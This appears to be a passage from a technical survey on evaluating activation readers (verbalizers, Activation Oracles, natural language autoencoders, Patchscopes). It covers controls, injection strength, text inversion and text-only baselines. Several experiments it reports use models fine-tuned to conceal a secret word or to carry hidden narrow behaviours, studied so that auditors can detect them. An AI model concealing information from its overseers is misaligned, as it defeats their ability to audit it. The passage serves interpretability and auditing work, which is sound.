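| Gemma 3 12B | 25.8 | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8 | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 13.5 | 0.3 |

The 14 to 27 percent in the first column includes positions in the models' replies, where hints could reveal the word. The comparison on identical text avoids this problem and gives nearly as strong a result for three of the four models. At the same token, the explanation mentions the moon when the activation comes from the "moon" model and ships when it comes from the "ship" model. Neither the text nor a tendency of the verbalizer to produce certain words can explain that pattern. This is about the clearest evidence available that a reader can recover information about a model that is not in the model's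 input text.

This is evidence about only one kind of fact, though. Fine-tuning on a single word may leave a much stronger trace than an ordinary belief or intention. The explanations that included the right word also contained the usual invented details. For example, when a prompt simply asked for the secret word in a one-word answer, the explanation for Gemma 3 12B's "moon" model described a quiz with trivia about the moon, although the text contained no trivia.

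### "Book" in the wrong models' readouts

With more words, the same comparison can show which words a reader produces by default. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used 20 secret words for each of the same four original models. They gave the verbalizer the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's at the same token of the same text. The prompts were neutral requests, such as asking for a bedtime story about a shy robot, and never mentioned the secret word.

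They then made a table for each original model, with a row for every fine-tuned model and a column for every secret word. Each cell gives the percentage of that model's readouts that mention the word. Mentions are correct on the diagonal and false positives everywhere else. For most words, the percentage was clearly higher on the diagonal, but "book" appeared in 40 percent of the readouts for Qwen2.5 7B models that were hiding some other word. "Song" had the same problem to a lesser degree.

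Both words had looked like successes because hit rates were high for the models that concealed them. The proper baseline for "book" is the rate in its own column. If the "book" model's readouts mentioned books 45 percent of the time, only 5 points would be specific to that model. An average over all 20 words would largely hide this, because most of the other columns are close to zero.

The scoring rule makes the problem worse because each readout consists of four sampled descriptions and counts as a mention if any of them contains the word. If the samples were independent, a word that appeared in 12 percent of descriptions would appear in 40 percent of readouts (1 − 0.88⁴). The type of input may also matter, because a difference between two activations lacks the large component that all activations share, which makes it an unusual input for a verbalizer trained on whole activations.

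Blasi Núñez and colleagues used the same kind of table to check a new training method. They trained verbalizers further on activation differences and analogies, with a bonus for naming the right word, and tested them on seven secret words not used in the training. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average rate for the correct word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent. Most false positives stayed below 2 percent, which suggests that the verbalizer had not simply learned to mention more nouns. Before the training, "leaf" appeared in about 5 percent of the readouts for every test model. The training removed this problem, but "snow" began to appear for several of the wrong models, in up to 12.6 percent of readouts. For Gemma 3 12B, the correct rate rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent, with false positives at or below 1 percent.

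In another training run, with half the bonus, words such as "secret" and "hint" came to appear in nearly all of the descriptions, at almost every position. Blasi Núñez and colleagues conclude that this verbalizer was describing a concealment game whatever its input was. Swapping activations between the 20 secret-word models could not have detected this, because all of them conceal something and the description would be true of each. The donor has to lack the property being described, so here it would have to be a model that conceals nothing.

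### One ingredient of a composed activation

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested whether verbalizers respond sensibly to arithmetic on activations. From the analogy "Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq", one can build the vector

h(Greece) − h(Athens) + h(Baghdad)

and check whether the description mentions Iraq. They did this for 30,176 combinations of word pairs, which also covered currencies, family relations and grammatical forms. With activations taken at the words themselves, descriptions named the target in 80 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the model. They almost never named the subtracted word.

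The verbalizer may have responded to only part of the combination, because a description of Baghdad alone might well mention Iraq. The researchers therefore injected the third word's activation by itself and discarded every analogy for which this produced the target. The composed vector still led to the target in 77 to 82 percent of the remaining analogies. At the token that opens the assistant's turn, the same restriction lowered the rate for Gemma 3 12B from 73.5 to 39.8 percent, so part of its apparent success there came from the third word alone.

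They also checked the descriptions that named neither of the two added words. These mentioned the target even more often, in 91 to 95 percent of cases, which the researchers take as evidence that the verbalizer did not reach "Iraq" by first writing "Baghdad" and then moving to a related word. This is weaker evidence than injecting an ingredient on its own, because it selects descriptions by what they contain instead of changing the input. A description has room for only a few ideas, so one that leaves out Greece and Baghdad has more room for Iraq.

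## How strongly the vector is injected

The controls described so far change which vector the reader receives. A researcher must also choose the injection scale, and a poor choice can make a good reader's output seem independent of its input. If the control vectors and the real activations differ in length, the control gap may reflect length as well as content.

### What the length changes

The normalization before each attention module and each MLP removes a vector's length. If a researcher replaces a placeholder's embedding with a vector v, the first attention module receives practically the same input from v, 2v and 3v. But the model normalizes only a copy. The residual stream keeps the vector at full length, and each module adds its update to that. An update changes the direction of a longer vector less, so the original length still affects the direction that the next module receives.

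Suppose that the next 16 modules (eight layers) each add an update of length 1, at right angles to the injected vector and to the other updates. If the injected vector has length L, its share of the total squared length after n updates is

L² ÷ (L² + n)

| Length L | Share after 1 update | Share after 16 updates | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6% | Too weak |
| 4 | 94% | 50% | Adequate |
| 40 | 99.9% | 99% | Too strong |

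At length 1, the reader's own updates soon outweigh the vector. Some of its information may survive because the first modules can extract it and pass it on, but they normally process token embeddings and may extract little from a middle-layer activation. At length 40, the updates barely change the direction, so the sixteenth module receives almost the same one as the first, and later modules can't use the earlier modules' results at this position. At length 4, the later modules receive both the vector and the results of earlier processing.

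Only the vector's size relative to the updates matters, and the best ratio depends on where the vector enters and which layers have to interpret it. In natural language autoencoders for open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inject the activation at the bottom of the stack and make it much longer than a typical token embedding. They suggest that the extra length carries the vector nearly unchanged through the early layers to layers whose weights can interpret it, but they have not studied this mechanism closely. If they are right, a strength that would be excessive halfway up the stack may be suitable at the bottom.

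When a tool adds the vector to the placeholder's own, the injected vector's influence also depends on its length relative to the placeholder's. If the two are equally long and at right angles, the injected vector initially accounts for half of the sum's squared length. Doubling its length raises that share to four fifths.

### Contradictory at low scales, generic at high ones

Kharlapenko and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, ran into this problem when they used a model to describe sparse-autoencoder features. A feature is a direction with no length of its own, so the researcher has to choose one. They asked Gemma 2B, a small open model, for the meaning of the word "X", replaced the activation at "X" with the feature's direction multiplied by a scale, and let the model complete the definition.

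At low scales, the definitions contradicted one another. At high scales, they became so general that they would fit almost anything. One example was a word or phrase "used to refer to something specific". Kharlapenko and colleagues attribute the contradictions to a signal too weak for the model to detect. The best scale varied between features. Pepper and colleagues, who built on this work, add that most vectors work only within a narrow range of scales, and that the text produced outside that range is just as fluent and confident.

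Failures were easier to recognize when Kharlapenko and colleagues asked the model to repeat "X" four times, because most failures then produced a blank or the word "repeat", probably copied from the prompt. A model asked for a definition can always define something, so its failures don't stand out in this way.

They tried two measures for choosing the scale without knowing the right description. The first, self-similarity, is the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the layer 16 activation at the last token of the prompt. If the reader has detected the feature, that activation should contain some trace of it just before the answer begins. When self-similarity stayed low at every scale, the method often could not explain the feature. But self-similarity keeps rising with scale after the descriptions become generic, so the scale that maximizes it is not the best one.

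They consider a value above about 0.01 a general sign of success. That threshold is low, because Gemma 2B's activations have 2,048 entries, so the cosine between a feature and an unrelated direction has a standard deviation of about 0.02. Self-similarity also didn't always match the quality of the descriptions. One feature with high self-similarity got wrong descriptions from both prompts, and another with low self-similarity got partly correct ones.

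The second measure is the entropy of the reader's distribution over the first token of its answer:

H = −Σ_t p(t) · log p(t)

The entropy of the reader's first-token distribution is low when the reader strongly favors a few tokens. It often had a local minimum at scales between 30 and 50, frequently where the description was best, and rose as the text became generic. But the lowest entropy usually came at a weaker scale, sometimes at 0, where the reader receives no feature. Low entropy is therefore no evidence that the reader has used its vector. A second measure compared the first-token distribution with the one produced by an average token embedding, which is close to a mean-vector control. This measure behaved much like entropy and was not pursued.

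Their final score is a weighted difference of the two rescaled measures that favors high self-similarity and low entropy. It placed the best scale among its top three much more often than either measure did alone.

The improvement in the descriptions was small. Kharlapenko and colleagues generated 32 descriptions per feature, at scales from 0 to 200, and had a Llama 70B model judge whether they agreed with existing labels. Agreement was about 51 percent with all 32 descriptions and about 54 percent with the three that the score ranked highest. If one good description were enough for agreement, the full set would have done at least as well as the top three, so either the poor descriptions lowered agreement or the judging was noisy. The labels were also a weak standard, because GPT-3.5 had written each one from only a few examples. When the researchers read 100 of the disagreements, they found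 5 to 10, depending on how strict they were, in which the reader had produced a correct description that the score ranked outside the top three.

### One feature at three scales

Pepper and colleagues give an example of how much the text can change with scale. They injected the same feature at three scales, with and without a trained adapter. Texts are written to match a description, and the hit rate is the percentage of them that activate the feature.

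| Scale | Untrained reader | Hit rate (%) | With trained adapter | Hit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small hill or mound, perhaps a burial site | 0 | Event listeners and callback functions in code | 100 |
| 2 | A device that detects and reports an event, such as an alarm | 17 | Code defining a new event handler or callback | 98 |
| 3 | A formal meeting or announcement | 3 | Code defining an event-handling function, typically for a graphical interface | 100 |

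The feature evidently responds to event-handling code. The untrained reader's closest definition was at scale 2, since an alarm at least reacts to an event, but its definition at scale 3 was about a different subject. All three of its definitions read like dictionary entries, so their style doesn't show which one to prefer.

The example overstates what training achieves, and Pepper and colleagues say they picked it by hand. The two readers also received vectors of different lengths at the same nominal scale. The adapter multiplies its input by a learned factor, which began training at 5 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 30 for the 70-billion-parameter one, and then adds the bias vector. A higher scale therefore lengthens the adapter's vector and also turns it away from the bias and toward the feature, which reduces the influence of the adapter's default description.

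The comparison is fairer when each reader gets its own best range of scales. With six suitable scales each on Llama 3.3 70B, the untrained reader had an average hit rate of 48.1 percent, close to the 50.0 percent scored by the automatically written labels. The best adapter was still clearly ahead at 69.7 percent. An adapter also makes the choice of scale less critical. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, more features got an accurate description at all six scales with an adapter than without one.

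### Three ways to set the strength

| Method | Length of the injected vector | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed constant | The same number for every activation | Natural language autoencoders |
| Norm matching | The length of the placeholder's own vector | Activation Oracles |
| Relative strength | A chosen multiple of the median activation length at that layer | Experiments on whether models notice altered activations |

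A fixed constant has to suit the reader model, so it must be found by search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained verbalizers at several scales, once with the correct summary for each activation and once with randomized summaries. A verbalizer trained on randomized summaries can learn their general style but nothing about particular activations. They chose the scale at which the two final losses differed most, so the search is a kind of mismatched-input control run during training. They call this method imperfect because a longer vector can also change the loss at the start of training.

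Across a range of open models, these searches led to a rule of thumb that sets the injection constant to the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer the activation comes from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbalizer as "meaningfully sensitive" to this constant, but they did not adjust it again during reinforcement learning. In informal tests, a learned affine map in front of the reader worked slightly better than a constant.

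Norm matching needs no search for an injection strength. Karvonen and colleagues adopted it so that one oracle could accept whole activations, differences between activations and sparse-autoencoder features without separate calibration for each. It keeps the ratio of the injected vector's norm to the placeholder's at 1, which is not necessarily the best ratio.

Injection strengths are easier to compare across experiments when they are stated relative to the length of the activations at the same layer. Rubin and colleagues add a vector whose length is α times the median activation length at that layer, so at α = 1 the vector is as long as a typical token's activation. An earlier experiment used a raw coefficient of 5 at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, where Rubin and colleagues measured a median length of 2.464, so its relative strength was about 2. At a layer where the median length is 20, the same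 coefficient would give a relative strength of 0.25.

The median is a better reference than the mean because a few tokens, usually at the start of a text, can have extremely long activations. If nine tokens have length 10 and one has length 1,000, the mean is 109 and the median is 10. A vector scaled to that mean would be almost 11 times as long as a typical activation.

Rubin and colleagues also varied the injection strength in their nine-sentence experiment. In networks with random weights, the probe's accuracy rose from 11.5 percent with no injection to only 12.2 percent at strength 1, then to 16.9 percent at strength 2 and 27.4 percent at strength 4. A test at strength 1 alone would have found almost no sign of a trace. In a trained network, accuracy rose from 14.3 percent with no injection to 24.3 percent at strength 1, 50.7 percent at strength 2 and 53.0 percent at strength 4, then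 fell to 48.1 percent at strength 8. They could not explain why the trained network scored above chance without an injection.

They point out that injections of equal relative strength can have different effects. When they asked OLMo 3 32B, an open model, which sentence they had altered, it answered correctly 89.6 percent of the time for injections at layer 0 and 37.7 percent at layer 6, both at strength 4.

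### Doubling the strength of an Activation Oracle

Bauer and colleagues varied the injection strength, starting from Karvonen and colleagues' norm-matching rule. Stronger injection improved overall performance on their benchmark only marginally, but doubling the strength raised the hallucination score, where higher is better, from 79 to 85 percent.

The name of that score is slightly misleading, because the score averages four tests: whether the oracle avoids obviously wrong claims, identifies the subject of the problem, detects missing information, and predicts a hidden number. An oracle can gain points on the last two by extracting more from the activation, even if it produces just as many made-up details elsewhere. Bauer and colleagues also trained a new oracle for each step of their improved recipe. The gain therefore applies to an oracle trained at double strength, and increasing the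 injection strength for an existing oracle might not help.

They suggest that a longer vector helps because language models tend to weight tokens about equally, and one token rarely determines a whole answer. Length can't counter this tendency directly, because attention works with normalized vectors. More likely, a longer vector helps by reducing interference from the question mark's own vector. At double strength, the injected activation makes up about four fifths of the squared length at the placeholder instead of half.

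Oracles and autoencoders differ in more than injection strength. On Qwen3-8B, every run in which Bauer and colleagues replaced the embedding with a vector of fixed length did considerably worse than runs using the additive rule. They did not test this formally, and the switch changes the layer, the rule and the length at once, so the result doesn't show which of them was responsible.

### Matching the control's length

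A control should use the same injection scale as the real run. Norm matching ensures this, as does a fixed constant, provided the software applies it to the control vectors too. Without rescaling, vector lengths can differ greatly. In an earlier example, the mean vector had length 3 and a typical activation had length 9.5, so the unscaled mean vector would enter at less than a third of the normal strength. The reader may then do badly only because the vector barely affects it.

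Rescaling the mean vector to length 9.5 makes the component that all activations share about three times as strong as in a real activation. A researcher can run the control with and without rescaling and check whether the gap remains.

Testing a reader at only one scale can also be misleading. In this invented example, the researcher tests real activations and a mean vector at three scales, setting both to the same length at each scale.

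| Scale | Real activation (% right) | Mean vector (% right) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 38 | 3 |
| 4 | 62 | 35 | 27 |
| 16 | 44 | 48 | −4 |

The reader's output seems not to depend on its input at scale 1 or 16, but it clearly does at scale 4. If the researcher chose scale 4 because the real activations did best there, the 27-point gap is probably too high, since some of it may be luck. Choosing the scale on one set of examples and measuring the gap on another avoids this. If the researcher instead reports the real activations' best score over all three scales, it should be compared with the mean vector's best score, which shrinks the gap to 14 points.

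Scale 0 is a useful addition to such a sweep. Multiplying either vector by zero gives the same input, so the real and control runs should differ only because of random sampling. Any larger difference points to a fault in the software.

### The best of several tries

Many experiments run a reader at several scales or layers and count the best result, which raises the score of even a reader that ignores its vector. If such a reader gives the right answer in 5 percent of independent tries, it has a 26 percent chance of at least one right answer in 6 tries and an 81 percent chance in 32. A control with only one try would not show this increase.

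Pepper and colleagues gave every method six candidates per vector. For each combination of reader and dataset, they used a small calibration run to pick six neighboring scales from a grid of 12 ranging from 0.1 to 23.3. The existing labels have no scale to vary, so the researchers entered each label either six times or once with five paraphrases.

Equal numbers of candidates are not enough if the scoring is noisy. Suppose a label has a true hit rate of 50 percent, and a researcher tests six identical copies of it on ten texts each. The best copy will score about 70 percent on average, just by luck. Pepper and colleagues therefore chose the best candidate using one set of generated texts and scored it on a fresh set.

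This is a fair way to report the score, but a user can get that score only by making the same choice. A user can do that for a sparse-autoencoder feature, because anyone with the autoencoder can write texts and check whether they activate the feature. For the Wikipedia topics, Pepper and colleagues took the best rank that the correct topic reached with any of the six descriptions, which requires knowing the correct topic. Under this rule, the full-rank adapter's score rose from 82.9 percent with one description to 93.7 percent with six, but a user who doesn't know the correct topic can't count on that gain.

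The usual Patchscopes rule allows even more tries because it counts an answer found at any of the reader's layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, that means 32 tries per question. Li and colleagues report the fraction of questions answered correctly, both under this rule and for a single target layer.

| Question | Any target layer, average of source layers 1–15 | First target layer only, source layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
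| A country's currency | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| A food's country of origin | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| An athlete's position | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| The company behind a product | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| A star's constellation | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The drop from 0.38 to 0.12 can't be attributed to the number of tries alone, because the source layers also differ. In another comparison by Li and colleagues, Patchscopes averaged about 0.10 from source layer 15. If those results follow the usual any-layer rule, the source layer could explain the whole drop. Layer 15 does hold the relevant information in some form. The trained LatentQA reader, which gets one try but receives the activations of all tokens, averaged 0.61 from that layer and 0.64 across layers 1 to 15.

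The athlete's sport has the highest score under either rule, but it is also the easiest answer to guess, since a few sports account for most famous athletes. The 0.73 can't be interpreted without knowing how often guessing alone would produce the right sport. To measure this, a researcher would inject the mean vector at all 32 layers and count how often the right sport appears in any of the outputs.

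### Letting another model choose the strength

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, handed the choice of scale to a grading model. Their Activation Difference Lens is a method for finding out what a model learned in fine-tuning, without access to the training data. It works as follows:

1. The researcher runs the original model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary texts, subtracts one model's middle-layer activations from the other's, and averages the differences at each of the first five token positions.
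2. The researcher rescales each average difference to the typical length of the fine-tuned model's activations, leaving out the first three tokens of each text when measuring that length because their activations are often abnormally long.
3. A Patchscopes prompt turns the vector into a list of likely tokens at 30 different strengths, from 0.5 to 200 times that length. The grading model picks the strength that gives the largest set of tokens with related meanings.
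4. The researcher also adds the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests. A binary search finds the highest strength at which at least eight of ten answers are still coherent.

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. Depending on the model, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the subject. An AI agent with the lens results and five queries to the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39 percent, even with 50 queries. The traces of fine-tuning became much weaker when the training data also included unrelated text.

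The grading model judges coherence, so the choice of strength does not depend on the right answer, unlike the best-rank rule for Wikipedia topics. The choice of position does depend on the right answer, because a second grader, which is given the purpose of the fine-tuning, marks the relevant tokens, and Minder and colleagues report the highest percentage among the five positions. As baselines, they scored the average activations of the original and fine-tuned models in the same way. With each of three grading models, these baselines gave far fewer relevant tokens than the activation differences did, so taking the best of five positions can't account for the result.

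The search for a strength is noisy. When three grading models chose strengths for the same vectors, their choices correlated at only 0.46 to 0.65, with no consistent bias toward higher or lower values. The chosen strength also depended on the type of fine-tuning, and was higher for the secret-word models and lower for a model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences. This agrees with the earlier finding that working ranges differ between vectors.

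Such tuning complicates comparisons between tools. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that tuning the lens's steering strength takes about 100 generated responses. They gave the same kind of activation differences to their oracle, using norm matching and no search for a strength, and the oracle matched the lens at identifying what six models had learned in fine-tuning.

Searching across 30 strengths for coherent tokens may also lead the grading model to find a plausible theme in a vector unrelated to the fine-tuning. Elsewhere in their paper, Minder and colleagues test whether removing the fine-tuning direction does more damage than removing an arbitrary one, using differences between pairs of unrelated activations from the original model as a baseline. Running the full 30-strength search on those differences would show how often the lens produces a theme that did not come from fine-tuning.

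## When the text comes from the prompt or from the reader's own knowledge

Suppose a target model reads "The official currency of Japan is", and a researcher injects its activations into a reader along with the question "Which currency does this country use?" The reader answers "the yen". It answers incorrectly when given a zero vector, the mean vector or noise instead, and it answers "the real" when given activations from the same sentence about Brazil. The reader passes every control described so far, because its answer depends on the content of the activation.

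But the reader may have taken only the word "Japan" from the activation and supplied "yen" from its own knowledge. It would then give the same answer even if the target model represented the won as Japan's currency. The researcher would learn only that the target model processed the word "Japan", which was obvious from the prompt.

This is an example of text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the work by Jakkli and colleagues, attributes many apparent successes of Activation Oracles to text inversion, since training on nearby tokens gives an oracle plenty of practice at recovering text. The paper treats answers that come from the oracle's own knowledge as a related confound.

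Input ablation can't detect the problem because a frozen target model computes its activations from the text in a fixed way. In the notation used earlier, with X for the text up to the point where the researcher copies the activation,

I(Y; H | X, q) = 0

For a given target model, fixing the text also fixes the activation, so the reader's output has nothing to vary with. This holds for both a perfect reader and one that only recovers the text. To tell the two apart, a researcher can keep the text fixed and change the target model, as in the same-text swaps described earlier, or compare the reader with a text-only baseline, a model that gets the text but no activation.

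### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues ran this baseline on a set of factual questions that earlier work had used to evaluate Patchscopes and LatentQA. They gave the target model's prompt and the question, as plain text, to an ordinary copy of the model and scored its answers the same way as the readers' answers. The table gives the fraction of correct answers for two models of about 8 billion parameters.

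| Question | Items | Llama, LatentQA | Llama, text only | Ministral, LatentQA | Ministral, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 128 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| A food's country of origin | 36 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| An athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| An athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| The company behind a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
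| A star's constellation | 176 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes averaged 0.38 on Llama and 0.27 on Ministral. The baseline, which had no access to activations, matched or beat both readers on average. Since the reader and the baseline started from the same weights, the reader should have scored higher if the activations had supplied useful extra knowledge.

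LatentQA and the baseline have tied averages on Llama, but LatentQA was significantly better on both athlete questions, which make up two thirds of the items. If every item counted equally, LatentQA would lead by about 0.71 to 0.66 on Llama and trail by about 0.66 to 0.69 on Ministral. It may lead on Llama because its reader, unlike the baseline, was trained on question answering and so gives shorter answers, which score better under the 20-token rule.

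The baseline measures whether activations give the reader an advantage over the prompt, which no vector control measures. Suppose a reader scores 64 percent with real activations and 5 percent with the mean vector, and the same model scores 64 percent when given the prompt text instead. The 59-point control gap shows that the reader uses its input, but the activations gave it no advantage over the text.

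A tie shows only that the benchmark can't distinguish a reader that works by text inversion from one that finds the answer itself in the target model's activations. The reader might have found "yen" there, while the baseline produced it from its own knowledge. A reader can also score below the baseline and still report something that the text lacks. A more sensitive test checks whether a judge does better with the text and the readout together than with the text alone.

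### Recovering the text first

For text inversion to explain these scores, the activations must contain enough of the text. Li and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. They trained a separate model to reconstruct passages from layer 15 activations, using 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset.
2. They used it to reconstruct the benchmark's prompts from their activations.
3. They had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstructions.

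With activations from every token, the answers were right 64 percent of the time on average, the same as with the original prompts. The LatentQA reader averaged 61 percent from the same layer. With a single activation, the reconstructions were worse and average accuracy fell to between 23 and 31 percent, depending on which models did the reconstructing and answering. Patchscopes averaged 10 percent when it also had only one source layer and one target layer.

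LatentQA did better than inversion on an athlete's position (0.68 against 0.58) and sport (0.83 against 0.76), although Li and colleagues write that inversion always wins in these like-for-like comparisons. The experiment shows that a reader could get most of these scores through text inversion, but it doesn't show that LatentQA or Patchscopes actually works this way.

Zhao and colleagues turned text inversion into a standalone method called AVPO. One model reconstructs the source text from a single activation without seeing any question, and a separate model, Qwen3-32B, answers from the reconstruction. After ordinary training on Llama activations, AVPO scored 0.458, between the Activation Oracle's 0.423 and LatentQA's 0.475. Zhao and colleagues then sampled eight reconstructions per activation and trained the reconstructing model to prefer those that preserved the gist, the details, and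 the names and numbers. Four rounds of this raised the score to 0.608, or 0.624 with a smaller reconstructing model.

Qwen3-32B also graded the answers and supplied most of the training signal, so some of the gain may come from adapting to the grader. The reconstructions also became repetitive. In 28 to 37 percent of them, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats. Still, a system that only recovers text and answers from it can compete with readers that answer questions directly. The questions all concerned the source text, so inversion is a legitimate way to answer them. AVPO also lets a user inspect the reconstruction and see which parts of an answer came from the second model.

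Training can itself reward natural language autoencoders for copying text, because the text determines the activation, and a description that quotes it can help the reconstructor as much as one that describes what the model is computing. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, call verbatim repetition of the context a degenerate solution to the training objective. They trained one version that receives activations from 12 consecutive positions, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full autoencoder. A high FVE is therefore possible without any insight into the target model, although the copying did not noticeably hurt the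 12-position version on their other tests.

### Facts that only one model knows

When the reader and target models know the same facts, a correct answer could come from either model's knowledge. To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset of invented people, each with a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned target models on these people's biographies and interviews but did not train the readers on them. A reader could then report an attribute only by getting it from the activations or by guessing.

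In the original version, each person's attributes fit the stereotypes associated with their name. In the shuffled version, the attributes are assigned at random. The fantasy version uses made-up names and attributes. The table shows the fraction of correct answers on Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
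| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the original version, the LatentQA reader named the right country 72 percent of the time. On the shuffled version, it did so 3 percent of the time, although the target model had been trained on the shuffled facts in the same way. The reader had apparently recovered the name and guessed a country to match. When Li and colleagues gave readers activations from the shuffled model, the answers fit the original attributes better than the ones that model had learned. The 12 percent for Patchscopes probably comes mainly from lucky guesses on sports and board games.

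The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret because a reader that has never encountered an invented food may be unable to name it, even if the activation represents it clearly. Li and colleagues therefore trained the reader on a larger set of 200 fantasy people, with at most ten possible values per attribute. They tested this reader on two target models, one that had learned the fantasy facts and one that had not.

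| Reader, trained on the fantasy facts | Target model knows the facts | Target model does not |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| LatentQA | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The readers did no worse when the target model knew nothing about these people. Li and colleagues point out that a faithful reader should have scored zero in that case, because there was nothing to find. The answers must have come from the readers' own training.

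Some of the correct answers may be guesses rather than remembered facts. Each attribute has at most ten values, so a reader that had learned only the list of values could be right at least 10 percent of the time by always choosing the most common one, and Patchscopes gets many tries. Running the mean vector through the same readers would show how much guessing contributes. Either way, without the second target model for comparison, a score of 0.24 on the knowledgeable target model would have looked like successful reading.

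### Descriptions that started out false

A reader's text also reflects the examples it learned from. To test how much the warm start matters for natural language autoencoders, researchers trained several on Qwen2.5 7B and changed only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start.

Irrelevant additions disappeared quickly. In one version, every description ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The autoencoder learned to add the sentence, and reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 updates. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions. After 200 updates, only 0.6 percent of the autoencoder's descriptions still mentioned the city. This is probably because descriptions have a length limit, and irrelevant words take up space without helping the reconstructor.

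The researchers told Claude to make every statement false but related to the text. False statements about the text persisted, and the researchers compared the result with a normally trained autoencoder.

| Starting descriptions | FVE before reinforcement learning | Final FVE | Plausible claims before (%) | Plausible claims at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21 | 7.6 |
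| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

The two autoencoders reconstruct activations almost equally well, so the descriptions from both must depend on the activations, and both would pass an input ablation. But one autoencoder's descriptions contain roughly ten times as many plausible claims as the other's, because of what Claude wrote at the start.

An untrue description can help the reconstructor in at least two ways. First, Claude usually quoted the text's final word correctly even when told to make everything up, and that word matters a great deal for reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on the last paragraph of Claude's descriptions, which covers the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, a false claim can help if it is related to the text, like the wrong king from the right dynasty in the earlier example.

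These small autoencoders were trained on 20,000 documents, while the standard recipe for this model uses 100,000. Claude also did the judging. Still, the low rate for the normal version is in line with what Lek and colleagues found for Anthropic's released autoencoder of the same model. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 does much better, so a different target model or more training data may reduce the problem.

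### Facts that the prompt does not contain

Activation Oracles are the main counterexample to the view that readers only recover text. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 people and fine-tuned several target models on it. They prompted the target model with only "My name is" and a name, then asked the oracle about that person's attributes.

Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5 percent without oracle training to about 14 percent with the full training data. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent, although the choice of training data made no clear difference for that model. A reader that recovers the prompt gets only the person's name, which doesn't help it guess the attributes because shuffling removed any connection between the two. Many attribute values belonged to just three to five of the 100 people, so always giving the same answer would typically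 be right 3 to 5 percent of the time. Most of the 14 percent must therefore come from what the target models had learned.

It is hard to say how good 14 percent is, because the facts may not be clearly present in the activations. The fine-tuned models answered open-ended questions about these people correctly more than 80 percent of the time, but were near chance when Karvonen and colleagues rephrased the questions as yes/no choices. Probes in the related experiment by Li and colleagues reached only about 25 percent.

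The 80 percent figure also shows that anyone could get these facts by asking the target model. They are therefore not privileged information under Li and colleagues' strict definition, which excludes anything prompting can reveal. The test does show that an oracle can report facts absent from the input text, which is a weaker but still important result.

The secret-word task comes closer to the strict definition because its target models are trained to withhold the word. The oracle scores 21 percent, against 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals, and that score can't come from the prompt. Methods that don't look inside the model are harder to beat. The best of them has the model complete a user's message that begins "The secret is". Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle matched or beat such methods on two of three kinds of secret.

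The same-text swaps in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* remain better evidence. Bauer and colleagues tried to address the problem during training by choosing questions that an oracle can't answer through text inversion. They report modest but significant reductions in hallucination and vagueness.

### A readout can help a weak judge

The result of a text-only baseline depends on who reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing chose three attributes that a model might use to predict the next word but has little practice reporting: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that gave away the answer. Qwen3-8B then had to name the attribute from either the document or an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations at four to eight random positions.

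Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 prompt wordings tested. The activations apparently contained information that the model could not report when given the text. In the factual benchmark, by contrast, the text was at least as good as the readout.

Claude Opus 4.8, however, did much better with the documents than Qwen3-8B did with the descriptions. The information was in the text, and a stronger judge could extract it. A developer with such a judge has little need for the readout. But in audits before release, the target model is often the strongest available, so the developer has no stronger judge to use.

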